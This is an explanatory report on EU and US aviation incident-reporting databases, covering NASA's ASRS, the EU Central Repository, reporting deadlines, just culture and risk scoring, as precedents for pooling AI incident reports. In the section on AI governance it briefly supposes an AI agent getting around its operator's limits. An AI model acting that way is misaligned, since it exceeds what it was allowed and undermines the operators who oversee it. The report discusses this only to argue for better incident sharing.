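# EU and US aviation incident-reporting databases as precedents for pooled AI incident data

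## Why aviation pools incident reports

Aviation incident reports describe what went wrong, or nearly did, in flight or on the ground. Specialists use them to find hazards before they kill anyone. Airlines, airports and air traffic control services keep their own reports, and public bodies also pool reports from across the industry and analyse them together. The European Union does this with a database called the Central Repository. In the United States, one of the main programmes is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. ASRS grew out of a 1974 crash in which a warning had not reached anyone outside the company that first received it.

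### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 bound for Washington flew into Mount Weather, in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles from Dulles airport. All 92 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the crew had diverted to Dulles because high crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National. When they were at 7,000 feet and 44 miles from Dulles, the controller cleared them for the approach to runway 12 without giving an altitude. The captain said 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and the first officer immediately began to descend.

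The chart gave 1,800 feet as the minimum altitude only for the last part of the approach. Until the aircraft passed Round Hill, about 18 miles from the airport, the minimum was 3,400 feet. The crew seem to have relied on the chart's side view, which left out Round Hill and its higher minimum. During the descent, the captain noticed the 3,400-foot figure, discussed it with the crew and decided that their clearance allowed them to go lower. Pilots were used to controllers keeping them clear of high ground, and the captain took the lack of a restriction to mean that none applied. The controller, however, considered the crew responsible for their own navigation and height above the terrain.

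Six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake in the same place. They descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, landed safely, and realised their mistake only when they reviewed the chart on the ground. The NTSB did not name their airline, but *Boeing 727-231*, a case history from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), identifies it as United. The crew reported the event through a company programme, then less than a year old, that let pilots report anonymously and promised not to punish them.

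United took the report seriously. Its staff spoke to the FAA's tower at Dulles and came away believing that controllers would in future issue this clearance about 30 miles out and watch the flights on radar when they had time. They also went through the approach with several of the company's pilots, all of whom read the chart correctly. The airline therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA or to change its procedures. It did send its pilots a notice warning them that "cleared for approach" generally left a crew on its own, and telling them to check the other minimum altitudes before starting down.

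The airline had only its own records, so it had some reason to treat the event as one crew's mistake. But others had encountered the same ambiguity. The US Air Force had questioned the procedure in 1967, and TWA itself had written to the FAA in July 1970 that the situation could be disastrous. Half an hour before the crash, according to the NTSB, the pilot of another airliner received a similar clearance, felt unsure, and asked the controller for a safe altitude. Six hours after the crash, another crew asked how far they were from Round Hill and learned that the controller's radar did not show it. Together, these events point to a fault in how controllers worded clearances, which retraining at one airline would not have fixed.

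The FAA accepts that wider circulation of United's findings might have prevented the accident. This is uncertain because the TWA captain had the correct figure in front of him and dismissed it, but the United notice addressed almost exactly the reasoning he used.

The FAA already knew about the misunderstanding before the crash, which retellings tend to leave out. It sent its controllers an internal notice about the problem in December 1970, then cancelled the notice the following June. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act on a problem it had known about for years as a contributing factor. The crash is evidence for sharing reports, but it also shows that sharing is not enough, because the FAA had received warnings from more than one organisation and still left the ambiguity in place.

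### What a pool adds to a company's own records

A second American crash illustrates the statistical reason for pooling. In August 2006 a Comair regional jet crashed after taking off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, the first fatal accident of its kind in 20 years. *Preventive Fusion* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that FAA analysts went back through the incident data and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events, with 22 contributing factors and nine airport layouts that made the error more likely. Jay Pardee, who led the FAA office responsible, thought that probably no single airline's database would have shown more than one of these events, if any.

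Pooling incident reports can reveal hazards that occur too rarely for one airline to recognize a pattern. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a confusing airport layout leads to a wrong-runway departure once in two million flights. An airline with 400,000 flights a year would have one about every five years, and would reasonably attribute it to a tired crew. Twenty-five airlines of that size would together have about five a year, and after a year or two an analyst could start looking for what the airports have in common.

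The Lexington figures also suggest that pooling reports makes a pattern possible to find, but that someone still has to look for it. Most of the 5.4 million records the analysts searched were already in national collections, including ASRS. The analysts found the pattern only after the crash, when they knew what they were looking for and had text-mining tools they had lacked a few months before. Pardee called it a "significant disappointment" that nobody had seen the accident coming.

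Pooling data can help analysts find a hazard without waiting for a crash, as a study of terrain alarms shows. In 2007 the FAA and the airlines launched a joint programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), to combine airlines' flight recordings and crew reports with the government's radar tracks and terrain maps. Crews had complained about the number of ground-proximity alarms on approaches to airports near mountains. *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans, 2009) describes how analysts matched the alarms with the combined data and found that the FAA had badly set several minimum vectoring altitudes, the lowest altitudes that a controller may assign to an aircraft in each block of airspace. Don Gunther of Continental Airlines, co-chair of the programme's board, said that analysing one airline's data would not have revealed this.

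The reason is different from the one at Lexington. An airline could tell from its own recordings that an alarm had sounded and where, but it did not have the radar data or the information needed to check the controllers' altitudes against the terrain. The gain came from combining different kinds of data, and more flights from the same airline would have helped very little. Gunther and Pardee helped to run the programme they describe, so their account may be too favourable, but the finding did lead to changes. *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018), a record kept by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint body of government and industry, lists the FAA's review and its changes to the altitudes as complete. It does not record how many alarms the changes have prevented.

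Pooling also lets a company compare its safety record with those of other companies. A safety manager at Southwest Airlines told Rosenkrans that his company's numbers were improving, but that it had never known whether its operation was extremely safe or only safer than before. His colleague Tim Logan cautioned that figures from different airlines may not be comparable, because airlines fly different aircraft with different alarm systems, some alarms are false, and the number of written reports from pilots is a poor guide to the number of events.

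European legislators reasoned similarly to the Americans. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) argues that national reporting systems work more efficiently in a network that exchanges information than in isolation.

### The basic terms

People in aviation use several words for things going wrong, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to count them.

*Occurrence* is the broadest term. European Union law applies it to any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. It therefore covers crashes but also small hazards, such as a terrain alarm that gives so many false warnings that crews stop believing it. An *accident*, such as the crash of Flight 514, is an occurrence in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or in which the aircraft suffers major damage or disappears. The Swiss accident investigator, the STSB, defines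 a *serious incident* as an occurrence in circumstances that "nearly led to an accident", for example a near collision that forces a crew to swerve.

In ordinary speech, a *near miss* is an event that did no harm but easily could have, such as United's October flight. In Europe today, that flight would probably count as a serious incident, because the annex to *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) lists "controlled flight into terrain only marginally avoided" as an example. Controlled flight into terrain means flying a working aircraft into the ground.

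A *mandatory report* is one that the law requires. For example, the captain of a European airliner must report a near-collision with another aircraft within 72 hours. A *voluntary report* is one that someone chooses to make, such as a note from a pilot who read a chart correctly but found it easy to misread.

A *taxonomy* is a fixed set of categories and fields for coding all reports, so that people can count and compare them. If one airline in 1974 had filed the Dulles misunderstanding under pilot error and another under controllers' wording, a search for either category would have missed the other airline's report. EU reporting databases must be compatible with ADREP, a taxonomy from the United Nations' aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

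*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which something could have gone wrong, and a count divided by exposure gives a rate. TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives the airline industry's world figures for 2025 as 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million. In 2024 there were 54 accidents in 37.9 million flights, or 1.42 per million. ICAO counted 25 accidents in its European region in 2025, a rate of 2.70 per million departures, which is about twice the industry's world rate. The two organisations do not count exactly the same events or flights, so these figures don't establish that flying in Europe is twice as dangerous. Without a shared taxonomy, comparing rates can mislead even when each is calculated correctly.

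### The European and American systems

EU law requires pilots, engineers, controllers and ground staff to report incidents to their employers, employers to report to a national authority or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and these bodies to send their reports to the Central Repository. Voluntary reports follow much the same route. EASA and national analysts then look for hazards that no single company or country can deal with alone. According to *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026), EASA takes up a problem as an EU safety issue only if it affects more than one organisation, type of product or country, or reaches beyond a single piece of infrastructure or national authority. Under a rule known as just culture, the law protects people who report honest mistakes but not those guilty of gross negligence or deliberate violations.

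ASRS began work on 15 April 1976. Witnesses at the inquiry into Flight 514 had said that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and had asked for a reporting system that gave immunity. The FAA paid for one but gave it to NASA to run, because NASA neither enforces the flying rules nor investigates accidents. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the system was designed to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. People send their reports directly to NASA, now generally more than 10,000 a month, and its analysts remove whatever could identify the reporter. The staff can alert whoever can fix a hazard, but they do not demand corrective action. NASA's Connell explained in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that people might stop reporting to a body that seemed to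 take sides.

Both designs involve trade-offs. A European authority can go back to the company that reported a problem and check what it did about it. But employees report through their employer, so a nervous employee may leave things out. People who report to ASRS have less to fear and can be more candid, but NASA has no power to make anyone act. Because reporting to ASRS is voluntary, a rise in reports may reflect more danger or only more willingness to report.

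### Why AI governance looks to aviation

NASA now runs a similar system for railways, and lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the American professions that have built their own. People who work on AI governance have become interested in the model because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, must now report certain incidents to governments, including the EU under its AI Act and California under SB 53. Each company reports separately. If an AI agent at one developer gets around its operator's limits, the staff there may take it for a quirk of one model, much as United took its near miss for one crew's mistake. Only someone with all the reports can tell whether other developers have seen the same thing, and a duty to file reports does not by itself give anyone the job of combining them. The comparison with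 aviation is limited because aviation draws its reports from thousands of crews and companies, whereas there are few frontier developers, so patterns may be harder to establish and companies harder to disguise.

The evidence for all this is uneven. Legal texts establish who must report what, but not whether they do. EASA and NASA operating records show the volume of reports and some of the warnings that resulted. Academic studies test how far the data can support statistical conclusions, and surveys cover what aviation staff report and what they withhold. The investigation of the 2025 midair collision near Reagan National airport in Washington provides a harder test of incident reporting, because the data contained signs of the danger beforehand. The record on AI is much shorter, consisting of the incidents of 2026, some published proposals, some calculations about small groups of reporters,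 and a few trials of sorting AI incidents into common categories.

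## How EU law moves a report from the crew to the Central Repository

Regulation 376/2014 has applied across the European Union since 15 November 2015. It sets out who must report an aviation safety event, how quickly, what recipients must do in response, and who may read the report.

### The 2003 directive and its replacement

The regulation replaced Directive 2003/42/EC, which required each EU country to run a mandatory reporting system and share the information with the others. Two laws followed in 2007. One covered putting national data into a central repository, which is therefore older than the current regulation, and the other covered giving some of that data to people in the industry.

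The directive had serious gaps. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) says it had no rules on analysing the reports and did not cover airlines, airports or other organisations. Countries also applied it differently, partly because they had other European and international reporting rules to follow, and Europe ended up with several databases. According to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*, the directive let countries choose whether to run a voluntary reporting system, did not require EASA to take part in collecting reports, and left light aircraft out of its list of reportable events.

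In 2012, while preparing a new law, the Commission set four aims that correspond closely to these weaknesses. The first was for authorities to collect reports of every event that endangered safety, and the second was for them to keep complete, good-quality records. The third was for them to have proper access to the safety-critical information in the repository and to use it only for safety. The fourth was for someone to analyse the reports, deal with the hazards and check that the remedies worked.

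The 2014 regulation made it compulsory to have voluntary reporting systems, extended the rules to EASA and light aircraft, and placed duties directly on companies, which must analyse their reports and act on what they find. Some companies already had to do this under other safety rules. The Commission concluded in 2020 that the main change to analysis was the strict deadlines.

### Who must report a runway incursion

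Suppose an Irish airline's crew is taxiing for takeoff at night at an airport in Portugal. The painted line where aircraft must stop before the runway has worn away, and the captain misses it and brakes with the aircraft's nose over the runway's edge. A controller tells an arriving flight to abandon its landing, and nobody is hurt. This is a *runway incursion*, meaning that an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be.

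The European Union requires seven groups of people to report events that may pose a significant risk:

- captains
- people who design, build, maintain or modify aircraft
- people who sign aircraft off as fit to fly
- air traffic controllers and flight information officers
- airport safety staff
- technicians who look after navigation equipment
- ground handlers, such as those who refuel and de-ice aircraft

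If the captain cannot report, the duty passes to the next crew member in the chain of command.

A separate regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015), lists the events that must be reported. It includes an "actual or potential" runway incursion in its parts on flight operations, air traffic services and airports, so the captain, the controller and the airport's safety staff all have a duty to report, each through a different employer. Because potential incursions count, the captain would probably have had to report missing the line even if the aircraft had stopped just short of the runway.

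A crew must report any rejected take-off, bird strike or use of the crew's oxygen. Other entries on the list, such as a misunderstood radio message, apply only if the reporter judges that the event endangered someone or could have done so. Pilots of light aircraft, gliders and balloons have a simpler list, and Poralla said in June 2026 that a list for drones would follow soon.

The voluntary channel covers events that are not on the list and people who have no duty to report. The first officer has no duty while the captain is able to report, but could still report separately. The same hazard can fall under either channel depending on who notices it. Serious deficiencies in an airport's markings are on the list for airport staff but not for flight crews, so a pilot who saw that the paint had worn away but stopped in good time would make a voluntary report.

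Every company, every country and EASA must run a system for voluntary reports. A company has to pass on a voluntary report only if it may involve an actual or potential safety risk, although a country can require companies to pass on all of them.

### From the captain to the national authority

The captain has 72 hours from learning of the event to report it, unless exceptional circumstances, such as having no means of reporting, prevent this. The airline then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022), which combines the law with the Commission's guidance, confirms that the two periods are separate. A report can therefore reach the authority six days after the event without anyone missing a deadline.

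If the airline's monitoring of flight recordings detects an event that the crew did not notice, the crew's 72 hours begin only when they learn of it. If the airline then asks them for a report, the airline's own 72 hours begin when it receives that report. The Commission does not hold an airline accountable for failing to pass on an event that nobody reported to it.

Employees normally report to their employer. The regulation also allows them, "failing that", to report to a national authority or to EASA. Under the Commission's guidance, which interprets these words broadly, a pilot who lacks confidence in the airline's system may report directly to the authority instead, but should not report the same event to both.

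In this case the airline reports to the Irish authority, because Ireland certified it. Companies that EASA itself certifies, such as aircraft designers, report to EASA.

### What goes into the record

The captain can write the report in any form, but the airline has to turn it into a record with fixed fields. Every record needs a headline, date, place, category, event type, narrative and risk classification. For the incursion, the airline must add the aircraft's type, registration and call sign, the operator, the phase of flight, the departure point and destination, the airport and the position on it, and whether air traffic control contributed. Staff cannot leave a relevant field blank, though they can enter "unknown" if they have to.

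The airline codes this information using the ADREP taxonomy, in a format that loads directly into ECCAIRS, the software that national authorities and the Central Repository use. Large companies can send files in bulk, and smaller ones can fill in a form on a European website.

Companies, national authorities and EASA must all check the quality of their records. The Commission's guidance lists four problems to look for: data-entry errors, missing data, misuse of the taxonomy, and differences between what the reporter first wrote and what went into the database. In the invented case, the coded record might leave out the worn paint the captain described.

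The Irish authority stores the record in its national database, reviews the risk classification, and must send the report to the Central Repository within 30 days of entering it. The regulation sets no deadline for the entry, but the Commission expects it to take almost no time because the formats are compatible, according to its guidance for national authorities in EASA's *4.1 What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?*. Information subject to export controls does not have to go to the repository.

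### The duty to find a remedy

Besides filing the report, the airline must analyse every report it collects, alone or together with similar ones, to find the underlying hazards. It must then decide what action those hazards require, take it promptly and monitor whether it works. It must also keep its staff informed of this action, which gives them a reason to continue reporting.

If the analysis reveals an actual or potential safety risk, the airline must send the authority any preliminary results and the action it plans within 30 days of the captain's report. The final results are due, in principle, within three months. The Commission accepts that complex cases may take longer and warns against rushing to finish an analysis before the airline has found the root cause.

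The table gives the latest dates for an incursion on 1 March, assuming everyone waits until the last day and the authority enters information as soon as it arrives.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The captain reports to the airline | 72 hours after learning of the event | 4 March |
| The airline reports to the authority | 72 hours after learning of the event | 7 March |
| The airline sends preliminary results, if it has found a risk | 30 days after the captain's report | 3 April |
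| The authority sends the report to the Central Repository | 30 days after entering it in the national database | 6 April |
| The airline sends its final results | In principle, three months after the captain's report | 4 June |
| The authority sends those results to the Central Repository | Two months after storing them | 4 August |

The captain's account would reach the repository after about five weeks, but an explanation might take five months. That is fast enough to find a pattern that builds up over years, but much too slow for a hazard that could cause an accident next week.

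A European airline that had a near miss like United's at Dulles would have to report it to the authority and, if the airline found a risk, send its analysis too. If the authority considers the airline's remedy inadequate, it must ensure that the airline does more. The airline's analysts still judge first whether there is a risk, but the authority can ask to see their analysis of any event reported to it.

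The Commission does not expect authorities to investigate every report in detail, and they may close some on receipt. For companies outside their normal oversight, such as ground handlers, authorities must monitor the remedies but need not carry out inspections. EU rules specifically for ground handlers apply from March 2028.

In the invented case, the airline can warn its crews about the stop line, but repainting it is the airport's job. The airport and the controllers report to the Portuguese authority, while the captain's report has gone to the Irish one. Both sets of reports end up in the Central Repository, but someone would have to look there to connect them.

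The regulation requires an authority to forward information as soon as possible if another country may need to act on it. The Commission's guidance limits this mainly to cases where the company concerned and its authority have not heard of the event, or where the company has not dealt with it properly. The guidance also covers finished analyses of safety issues that may be relevant to another country. The Commission found in 2020 that countries sometimes put reports into the repository without notifying the other countries concerned.

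National authorities must also tell EASA about any high-risk issue they find in the reports that might affect EASA's safety planning or need faster action, as separate EASA guidance explains.

### How the law protects the person who reports

The captain in this example has to report what may be the captain's own mistake, so the system depends on how the report is handled afterwards. Inside the airline, the staff who handle reports may reveal personal details to colleagues only when absolutely necessary for an investigation. The national and EASA databases must not contain any personal details.

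Anyone with the crew roster could still work out who the captain was, because the record includes the airline, the date, the aircraft's registration and the call sign. EU law uses *anonymisation* to mean a stricter form of de-identification, in which officials also remove the company's name and any other detail that might reveal who was involved. Officials anonymise much of what they release to outsiders, but not the records that authorities share with one another.

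The just culture rule forbids the airline to penalise the captain, or anyone else mentioned in the report, on the basis of what the captain wrote. The first exception is wilful misconduct. The second is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Missing a worn line at night would fall well short of either exception, but taxiing onto a runway after deliberately ignoring a controller would probably qualify.

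The state must not bring proceedings over an unintended breach of the law that it knows about only from a report. If it brings disciplinary or administrative proceedings for another reason, it must not use the report against the people involved. The same two exceptions apply.

These protections have gaps:

- **Criminal law.** National criminal law takes precedence, so a country may allow prosecutors to open a case on the basis of a report.
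- **Civil claims.** People who suffer harm can still sue if national law lets them.
- **Other sources.** The bar on proceedings covers only breaches that the state learns of through reports. If it finds out in some other way, for example from a passenger's complaint, the bar does not apply.
- **Safety measures.** The Commission's guidance allows authorities to suspend a pilot's licence or require more training if safety demands it. In law these are not punishments, but a pilot deciding whether to report may see little difference.

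Staying silent is also risky. According to the regulation's preamble, people who deliberately fail to make a required report should lose their protection and face penalties if someone else's report mentions them. In the invented case, the controller's report would probably mention the captain's aircraft.

Each company must write just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and each country must name a body that employees can complain to if an employer breaks them. The preamble asks countries not to prosecute officials whose assessment of a report was reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong. The legislators were concerned that a danger can look obvious in old reports once an accident has happened, as the wrong-runway events did after Lexington.

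Companies and authorities may use reports only to maintain or improve safety, not to assign blame or liability. The Commission takes this to mean that they cannot give reports to the press or, normally, to the courts. However, if investigators have opened a formal inquiry into an accident or incident, a court or another competent authority can order disclosure when it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to that investigation and future ones.

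### Who can see the data

Aviation authorities and accident investigators throughout the EU have full online access to the Central Repository, including records from before 2015. So do the Commission, EASA and Eurocontrol (the European air traffic management organisation).

Airlines, airports, manufacturers, maintenance companies, training organisations, researchers and foreign authorities cannot search the repository themselves. They must apply to an official contact point in their own country, or to the Commission if they are outside the EU, and explain what they want and why. Officials decide each request and release only what its purpose strictly requires.

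A company can obtain identifiable information about its own equipment and operations. It normally receives information outside its field as totals or in anonymised form. The company may use the information only for the purpose for which it was requested, and may not pass it on without written consent. Pilots, controllers and engineers can also apply as individuals, but only for information about their own work.

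By the end of 2019, officials had received 86 requests and refused six. That is few requests for such a large industry. Companies may get what they need from published reviews and their own authorities, or few may think to ask.

The preamble also discourages using the data to set benchmarks for safety performance, so an airline that wanted to compare itself with others, as Southwest did, could not count on being able to use the repository to do so.

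The public has no right to see any of the reports. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this in *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (2024), a case about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 on its way from Amsterdam. Two Dutch media companies asked for the reports about Ukraine stored that year, to find out what the Dutch authorities had known. The ministry found three in the national database and refused to release them, without checking whether other countries had more.

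The court held that neither the public nor the media has a right of access, however important the event, and that a country may impose complete secrecy. It reasoned that people will report only if they trust the authorities to keep the information confidential, and that journalists can still look for it elsewhere. It also considered the restriction proportionate because some information is still published. Each country must publish a yearly safety review with totals, trends and action taken, and may publish anonymised reports. Accident investigators must publish their final reports.

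The yearly reviews and anonymised reports come from the same authorities whose performance an outsider might want to check. If an authority ignored a warning, the public might learn of it only from investigators after an accident, as happened with the FAA's failure to act before the crash of Flight 514.

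## How the EU turns stored reports into safety priorities

The three reports of the invented runway incursion reached the Central Repository through Ireland and Portugal. To learn from them, analysts have to find all three with one search, compare the event with hundreds of thousands of others, and pass what they find to someone who can change a rule or a procedure. The EU has a shared data format, a shared risk score and a yearly planning cycle for this work.

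### A shared format

The format predates the legal duty to use it. According to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2014*, the European Commission's transport directorate asked the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, in 1993 to try out an automated system that could gather incident data from incompatible sources. The project was named the European Co-ordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems (ECCAIRS), and authorities now use the second version of the system to collect, share and analyse reports. EASA argued in 2014 that flying in Europe had become so safe that one country's data no longer gave enough detail.

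Each occurrence category in the ADREP taxonomy has a unique name and identifier, a definition, and notes to help people code events, as EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) explains. The airline's record of the incursion might look like this once the Irish authority has reviewed it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline | Aircraft passed worn stop line at night; arriving flight abandoned its landing |
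| Date and place | 1 March, at the Portuguese airport |
| Occurrence class | Incident, or serious incident if a collision nearly happened |
| Occurrence category | Runway incursion |
| Phase of flight | Taxi |
| Air traffic control contributed | No |
| Reporting entity | Aircraft operator |
| Key risk area | Collision on runway |
| Risk score | X4 |
| Narrative | The captain's account, including the worn paint |

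An analyst who searches for runway incursions at this airport will find the record whichever country sent it. The analyst can also tell from the date, place and call sign that the Irish and Portuguese records describe the same event. The worn paint is harder to find because it is mentioned only in the narrative, which a count of coded fields does not cover.

### Scoring the accident that could have happened

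Authorities also need to know which records matter most, and the occurrence class is a poor guide. In EASA's example, a near-collision between two aircraft in the air counts only as a serious incident, while a ground vehicle hitting an aircraft and causing substantial damage counts as an accident, even though the near-collision is more dangerous.

The European Risk Classification Scheme scores an event by the accident it could have become. Each score consists of a letter for the severity of that accident and a digit for how close the event came to becoming it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the full method, which national authorities have had to use since January 2023.

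To find the letter, an official first chooses the most likely type of accident from ten *key risk areas*, such as airborne collision, terrain collision or fire. The official then estimates how many people could have died, mainly from the size of the aircraft and whether it was near a populated area. X stands for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for one, and E for injuries or minor damage only. An event that could not have led to an accident gets an A. Some types of accident are capped, with running off the runway limited to S and damage on the ground to M.

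The digit depends on eight safety barriers, each with a weight from 1 to 5. The official identifies the barrier that stopped the event from becoming an accident, then determines which later barriers would still have been in place. Earlier barriers do not count, because the event had already got past them. For the incursion, suppose the arriving airliner has 180 seats and is still two miles out when the controller notices the problem.

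| Barrier | Weight | What happened | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and upkeep of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Failed: the paint had worn away | 0 |
| Planning before the flight or other activity | 2 | Did not prevent the incursion | 0 |
| Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | Failed: the aircraft passed the line without clearance | 0 |
| Awareness of the danger and action against it | 2 | Stopped the event: the controller sent the arriving flight away | 2 |
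| Warning systems | 3 | The official assumes that an alarm would have sounded | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 | The official assumes that the arriving pilots could still have climbed away | 1 |
| Protections, including luck | 1 | The official assumes that the aircraft might still have missed each other | 1 |
| Low energy | 1 | Does not apply to collisions on a runway | 0 |

The points add up to 7, which becomes a 4 in a table that converts sums from 0 to 18 into digits from 0 to 9. A low digit means little stood between the event and the accident, and 0 means the accident happened. The incursion therefore scores X4, which falls in the elevated-risk band, the middle of three colour bands.

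Three of the 7 points are for an alarm that the official only assumed was there, because the scheme gives an assumed barrier as many points as one known to have been working. If the airport has no such alarm, the sum falls to 4 and the score becomes X2, which is in the high-risk band. If another official decides that the controller acted at the last moment and treats this as a late recovery, only 2 points remain and the score is X1.

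These differences grow when analysts add scores together. Each score has a numerical value that rises tenfold for every step towards the accident. X4 is worth 100, X2 is worth 10,000 and X1 is worth 100,000, so two officials who read the same report could give it values that differ by a factor of a thousand.

A common scheme still requires this kind of judgement, but it makes disagreements easier to settle. If Ireland calls the incursion minor and Portugal calls it severe, their analysts can check whether the airport had an alarm and how far out the arriving flight was. If each authority used its own scale, the analysts would first have to work out whether they disagreed. Totals for Europe would also be hard to interpret, because aviation would seem more dangerous in countries with strict officials. The Commission wanted authorities to be able to compare key risk areas across the system and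 to notice quickly when an event needs urgent action.

Weighting occurrences by risk changes which problems rank highest. In the air traffic management records that authorities had scored, terrain collision accounted for only 289 of 9,533 occurrences. A plain count would have placed it below ground damage and several other areas, but it ranked third for total risk, behind airborne collision, with 3,786 occurrences, and collision on the runway, with 903. The scale is also so steep that a single X1 outweighs 999 X4s, and one badly scored record can therefore distort a total more than hundreds of careless entries about small events.

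### How completely authorities fill in the scores

EASA found that only 46% of the about 690,000 records the Central Repository received in 2023 and 2024 had a risk score. The field was blank in another 41%, although the law requires a score, and marked "pending" in 13%. One country, which EASA does not name, accounted for 83,512 of the 87,391 pending records.

Ranking key risk areas requires both the score and the area, but only 28% of the records had both. The law does not require authorities to record the area, although they normally have to choose one to calculate the score. Among accidents and serious incidents, almost half of the records had both.

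Some of the scores that authorities did enter look wrong. About one in five of the scored accidents and serious incidents were scored as low risk, which EASA does not expect of events that harmed people or nearly did. In the other direction, authorities gave scores of X3 or X4 to 1,555 events that they had also classed as having no effect on safety. A few of these scores may be defensible, but there are too many for all of them to be unusual cases.

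The scheme was new in 2023, and completion improved in 2024. For now, the European ranking of risks depends on 28% of the 690,000 records, or more than 190,000. That is a large sample, but the pending scores show that the missing scores are not spread evenly, so a hazard common mainly in the country that left its scores pending could rank too low.

### The size of the repository and what a rising count means

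The repository held 953,633 reports at the end of 2014, according to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2014*. Countries added an average of 6.6 reports a day in 2003, 127 in 2007 and 398 in 2014. The 690,000 records from 2023 and 2024 average about 940 a day, more than twice the 2014 rate.

The latest published total is less certain. The ECCAIRS website gives an undated figure of 2.3 million occurrence reports, which looks low. The total for 2014 and the records from 2023 and 2024 already add up to 1.64 million, which leaves only about 660,000 for the eight years in between. At the 2014 rate, countries would have sent in nearly 1.2 million over that time. The figure may be out of date or may leave out some older records, and the true total is probably at least 2.8 million.

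EASA also calculates the number of reports per 1,000 take-offs and landings. This rate rose from 15 in 2016 to 20 in 2019. It jumped to 30 in 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic much more sharply than reporting, and has stayed above 30 since, reaching 35 in 2024.

EASA treats a large number of reports as a sign of a good safety culture, in which people speak up and authorities can deal with potential risks. It therefore does not take the more than twofold rise in reports as evidence that European flying has become more dangerous. It does regard a high number of serious accidents as bad news. This reasoning is sound, within limits, because an accident is hard to hide, while a small event is recorded only if somebody decides to report it.

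The rate is a rough measure, and 35 per 1,000 does not mean that something goes wrong on 3.5% of flights. EASA counts an event once for each organisation that reports it, so the invented incursion would add three reports. The traffic figures cover only airports with at least 80,000 airline movements a year and smaller ones that volunteer their data, while the reports come from everywhere.

The differences between types of organisation are also hard to explain by culture alone. Between 2019 and 2024, reports from airlines almost doubled and those from airports more than doubled, but reports from air traffic control providers fell by 4%. The providers' share of all reports dropped from about 25% in 2022 to 15% in 2024. If more reports always meant a better culture, controllers would have become less open just as pilots became much more so. A change in how providers file or code their reports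 seems at least as likely. The records are not enough to show which explanation is right, partly because the type of organisation is blank in almost a tenth of recent reports. Studies of the data have found other biases in the counts.

### From a pattern to a European plan

According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020), EASA interprets the records with the Commission and the national authorities through the Network of Analysts, which combines data from different countries to get a general picture of the hazards. The network began as a voluntary group in 2011, and the 2014 regulation gave it a legal basis. At the time of the Commission's review, it met twice a year.

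The Collaborative Analysis Groups add people from industry. In 2020 there were six groups, covering airline aeroplanes, general aviation, balloons, air traffic management, airports and ground handling, and human factors. Members look for emerging problems in their own field and tell EASA whether earlier remedies are working. Analysts can see from a count that runway incursions are rising at night, but they often need a pilot or an airport manager to explain why.

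When the analysts find a possible safety issue, EASA records it and makes a preliminary risk assessment. If the risk is high enough, the issue goes into a *safety risk portfolio*, a ranked list of problems for one part of aviation. EASA then studies the highest-risk issues in more detail, with help from the same groups, and proposes remedies. It compares their likely effects and consults its advisory bodies before choosing among them.

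Once EASA has the staff and money for a remedy, it adds it to the next edition of the European Plan for Aviation Safety, which its management board adopts at least once a year. EASA can take cheap or urgent measures, such as issuing a safety bulletin, without waiting for the next edition.

The last step in the cycle is the Annual Safety Review, which measures how safety has changed and which analysts use to look for new issues. The latest edition, which covers 2025, came out on 26 October 2026, according to EASA's *ASR 2026* (2026). For the 2025 edition, EASA took most of its accident statistics from its own database, to which accident investigators around the world report directly. It used the pooled reports in the Central Repository mainly to rank key risk areas and to monitor reporting. The pool therefore adds the many smaller events that investigators never see.

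EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* contains 129 actions, 15 of them new. EASA and its partners completed 31 actions in 2025. One new action is to write rules on how large aeroplanes can operate safely in supercooled large droplets, which are big drops that stay liquid below freezing and turn to ice when they hit an aircraft. In August 2024, an ATR 72 airliner flew into icing conditions near São Paulo, went out of control and crashed, killing 62 people. EASA described the crash in its 2025 review, and the rulemaking task appeared in the 2026 plan.

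The order of events suggests a link but does not prove one. The case is also weak evidence for pooling, because EASA would have learned of a crash this large from investigators even if nobody had reported minor icing events.

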